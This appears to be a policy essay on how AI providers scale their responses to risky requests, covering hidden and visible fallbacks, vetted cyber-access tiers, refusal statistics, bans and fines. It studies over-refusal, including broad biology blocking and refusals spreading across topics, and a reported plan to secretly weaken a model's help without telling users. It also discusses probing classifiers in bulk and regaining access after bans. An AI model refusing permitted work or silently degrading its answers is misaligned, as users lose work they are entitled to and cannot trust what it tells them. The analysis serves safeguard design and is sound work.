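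A fallback can also be secret. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping develop leading AI models, without telling users when this happened. The plan caused an outcry, and Willison quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then switched to a visible fallback.

The episode shows why providers may be reluctant to publish their thresholds. In the statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce fewer mistakes.

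A graded scale works only if users know about it, but disclosing how violations are detected could help users evade detection. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing the categories and penalties while keeping the details of detection private.

A safety margin also limits what people gain from probing, and better classifiers can reduce the number of harmless requests it blocks. Fable 5.1 has a wider margin than Fable 5 because it is better at computer attacks, but Anthropic reports that it blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Its classifiers still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, and Anthropic tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on security work.

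### Giving fuller answers to vetted users

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced an early form of verified access in May, with a specialised model in limited preview. In August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the external filters. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to do security work and refuse less.

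OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for advanced tasks, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, an ordinary user would get answers to 15, a Blue member to 20 and a Red member with the newest model to 950. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these tasks because the model itself still refused. This may help explain why some vetted users have complained that they were still blocked. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks that the test did not cover, so the figures do not show that it is useless. OpenAI also chose the prompts itself and counted whether the model responded, not whether the response worked.

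Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, while Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave selected security companies a two-week start.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue for defence, Red for advanced research and testing | Defense, Red Team, and Specialized for critical systems | Selected companies, then everyone |
| Who can join | Approved individuals and organisations | Individuals can join Defense only | Companies that Z.ai chose |
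| Limits on users | None announced | 75 people per organisation in Red Team, 25 in Specialized | None after the weights came out |
| Control after approval | Monitoring, approved uses, security keys for individuals | Monitoring, bans on some acts in every tier, withdrawal of access | None over downloaded copies |

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep matching their responses to the level of severity for as long as people use their services, but Z.ai could do so only until it published its model weights.

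Anthropic's rules exclude some people with legitimate needs. A freelancer who tests clients' systems by attacking them cannot join the Red Team tier, because it accepts only organisations. A small testing firm that lacks an accreditation or a published finding in its own name must have at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. People on the free plan cannot join at all. Anthropic also does not yet approve security products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

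Many of these excluded people can easily run an open-weight model, so they are among the users a provider is most likely to lose. Anthropic has a reason to keep them out of the higher tiers, since it is harder to pose as a company with staff, accreditation and a reputation than as a lone researcher. But a strict entry rule keeps out honest users as well as impostors.

Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though it warns that Red Team decisions are taking longer. It sets no target for the Specialized tier, where it reviews each organisation together with the American government. Hugging Face finished its investigation in hours. Verified access is therefore of little use to a defender who applies after an attack has begun, and a provider would do better to approve likely users in advance.

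A trusted account is also more valuable to a thief, and criminals already steal API keys to use ordinary models. OpenAI has required individual members to use physical security keys since September, and Anthropic makes organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days.

### Flat refusal where the harm could be catastrophic

A model should refuse some requests no matter who makes them. Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. Offering milder help would be pointless here, because the provider doesn't want the user to have any version of what they asked for.

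A harmless request that closely resembles a catastrophic one is a harder case. Refusing it would ordinarily be an over-refusal, but may still be justified. Suppose a provider blocks a million harmless biology questions whose answers would each have been worth $1 to the person who asked. The loss is $1 million, but the benefit is greater if blocking them lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than one in a million.

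Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5. It feared that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it had no classifier yet that could separate such work from medicine. It therefore blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

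In August, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The model now answers more questions about lab results and symptoms, but requests involving viruses, toxins and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Starting with limits that are too strict and loosening them as the classifier improves is sensible for a catastrophic risk, but it would be a poor policy for fiction, where one wrong answer does little harm.

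The argument depends on the hosted model giving dangerous help that people can't get elsewhere. If an open-weight model gives the same dangerous answer, the strict line burdens legitimate users just as much but reduces the risk much less. A provider should therefore test open-weight models on the same tasks before claiming that the burden is justified.

Strictness on one subject can also spread to others. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed a few per cent of the parameters in small models from Meta and Google to strengthen refusals in one category at a time, then tested the models on every category.

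| Harmful prompts about | Original Llama-3.1-8B refused | After strengthening refusals about crime | After strengthening refusals about sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Legal matters | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sexual content | 67.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Training the model to refuse requests about crime made it refuse sexual requests as often as training it to refuse them directly did. The parts of the model involved in different kinds of refusal overlapped heavily, which probably explains why refusal spread from one topic to the other. A provider that wanted stricter rules on crime and looser ones on erotica could end up with a model that is strict about both.

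The harm from this spread may be modest. Many providers would want to refuse the test prompts, and refusals of separate, harmless prompts rose much less, from 1.2% to at most 10.8%. Kasliwal and colleagues edited the parameters directly, ran each experiment once and used models with no more than 12 billion parameters. Large companies train much bigger models by other methods.

Separate classifiers are a partial solution, because changing the one for biology doesn't change how the model treats fiction. They also let a provider remove one restriction for a vetted group. For example, Anthropic's planned access for biologists would lift the biology safeguards and keep those on computer attacks. But a classifier cannot undo a refusal that comes from the model itself, as the results for Daybreak Blue show.

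### Warnings, bans and reports to the police

The classical theory applies directly to bans because a ban leaves users worse off than before they broke the rules. If a provider bans people for minor and severe breaches alike, a user who expects a ban for a minor breach has nothing more to lose by going on to a severe one. Giving a warning for the minor breach preserves a reason to avoid the severe one, because the user still has an account to lose.

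Providers seem to match these penalties to severity only partly. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts. Two-thirds of those from the first half of the study period fell below medium risk on Anthropic's own scale, but received the same ban as the more dangerous accounts. The sample contains only banned accounts, so we can't tell from it how many others received only a warning. A useful enforcement report would give the number of warnings, suspensions, bans and police reports at each level of severity, and the share of users at each level who offended again.

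Anthropic's programme for security workers grades its penalties more finely. If an organisation using its developer platform has too many members in a tier, it loses its special access until it is back within the limit. If it sells that access to customers without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. Anthropic can also narrow an organisation's access instead of withdrawing it.

Anthropic also imposes a small fine for some blocked requests. Users of Opus 5 and 5.5 usually pay nothing when a classifier blocks a request before the model starts to answer, but Anthropic charges for some of these requests if the classifier concerns biology, the development of leading AI models, or distillation. It charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it chose the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes.

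Fable 5's input price at launch was $10 per million tokens, so a 2,000-token prompt would cost two cents. That would hardly affect someone who asked one question, but 100,000 attempts to find a gap in the classifier would cost $2,000. The fine rises with the amount of probing rather than the harm of the request, which is reasonable for a penalty that mainly targets people who test safeguards in bulk.

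The ease of returning limits every account penalty. If an account is worth $200 to its owner, who can replace it for $20, a ban costs the owner only $20. If the provider detects 10% of minor breaches and 50% of severe ones, the expected penalties are $2 and $10, too little to deter anyone with much to gain. This concern is realistic, because the developers of the biology platform regained access to Claude within days of their ban.

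Verification raises the maximum penalty a provider can impose. If a company's approved access is worth $5,000 and it cannot reapply under another name, the same detection rates give expected penalties of $500 and $2,500. The provider can then penalize severe breaches meaningfully more than minor ones. It can create much of that difference just by detecting severe breaches more often, as Shavell's analysis allows.

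A police report is a heavier penalty, and a user can't escape it by opening a new account. Providers should save it for cases with strong evidence of a serious crime, since a mistaken report can do lasting harm to an innocent person and may frighten others into using models that nobody monitors. A refused request alone should not count as a breach. If 10,000 people send the same ambiguous request and 20 of them are attackers, banning everyone on the first attempt would punish 9,980 honest people.

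### A policy for cybersecurity requests

A provider could combine these responses as follows. The levels follow Anthropic's categories, but the policy is more generous than Anthropic's own at level 2.

| Level | Typical request | Public | Vetted users | Account penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse a log, repair a known flaw | Full answer | Full answer | None |
| 2 | Find a flaw that free tools can find | Full answer, with checks across the conversation | Full answer | None |
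| 3 | Turn a flaw into a working exploit | General answer, or fallback to a weaker model | Full answer within the approved work | Warning for repeated attempts to get around the limit, then suspension |
| 4 | Write ransomware, sabotage a water system | Refusal | Refusal | Ban for a clear attempt, and a police report if there is strong evidence of a planned attack |

The team would then have to choose how wide to make the safety margin. Suppose it receives 100,000 requests a week and compares two settings for its classifier.

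| Level | Requests | Restricted with a wide margin | Restricted with a narrow margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 4,900 | 4,655 | 4,410 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 | 97 |

The narrow margin allows full answers to 7,700 more requests at levels 1 and 2, but it also lets through 245 more at level 3 and two more at level 4. If 2% of the level 3 requests come from attackers, the narrow margin lets through about seven additional dangerous requests a week.

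The wide margin may also cause dangerous requests by driving people to unmoderated models. Suppose that the 7,700 requests come from different people, that 1% of those people set up an unmoderated model, and that one in 50 of those who do makes a single dangerous request there. The wide margin then causes about 1.5 dangerous requests and prevents seven. It would cause as many as it prevents if about 4.5% of the people set up an unmoderated model. But someone who has set one up can keep using it. If each dangerous user makes five dangerous requests instead of one, that share falls to about 0.9%.

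Evidence from other markets suggests that 4.5% is too high for an occasional refusal, but it cannot rule out 0.9%. On these numbers, displacement alone is an uncertain reason to narrow the margin. The lost defensive work may be a better reason, since even a few hundred useful repairs among the 7,700 requests could prevent more harm than seven dangerous answers cause.

Different figures would reveal when each part of the policy is going wrong.

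| Choice | What to track | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers at level 1 | Share of a hand-checked sample that the classifier blocks | Blocks cluster in one task, such as reading logs that contain malware |
| Full answers at level 2 | Conversations in which the answers add up to a level 3 result | Testers can regularly build an exploit without triggering a check |
| Fallback at level 3 | Blind comparisons with the best open-weight model, and how many users return within a month | Security workers prefer the open-weight model, or use of the service falls after a fallback |
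| Verified access at level 3 | Waiting times, reasons for rejection, completion rates and misuse by approved users | Approved users still meet refusals, or stolen accounts cause much of the misuse |
| Refusal at level 4 | Success rate of hired testers who try to get past it | The same method works on many kinds of attack |
| Account penalties | Repeat offences after a warning, and returns after a ban | Warned users go on to worse acts, or banned users are back within days |

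The team should compare these figures with those of similar users whose treatment did not change. It should also look separately at requests from people investigating break-ins, since these users can be blocked frequently even when the average block rate is low, and they often have the skill to leave.

The levels need regular review. When a developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, the team can give it a sample of level 3 requests and have experts check the answers. If the model reliably answers a certain kind of request correctly, restricting those requests on the hosted service no longer withholds much from a determined attacker. The team could then move that kind of request to level 2, unless the restriction still stops many casual attackers who would not bother to install another model.
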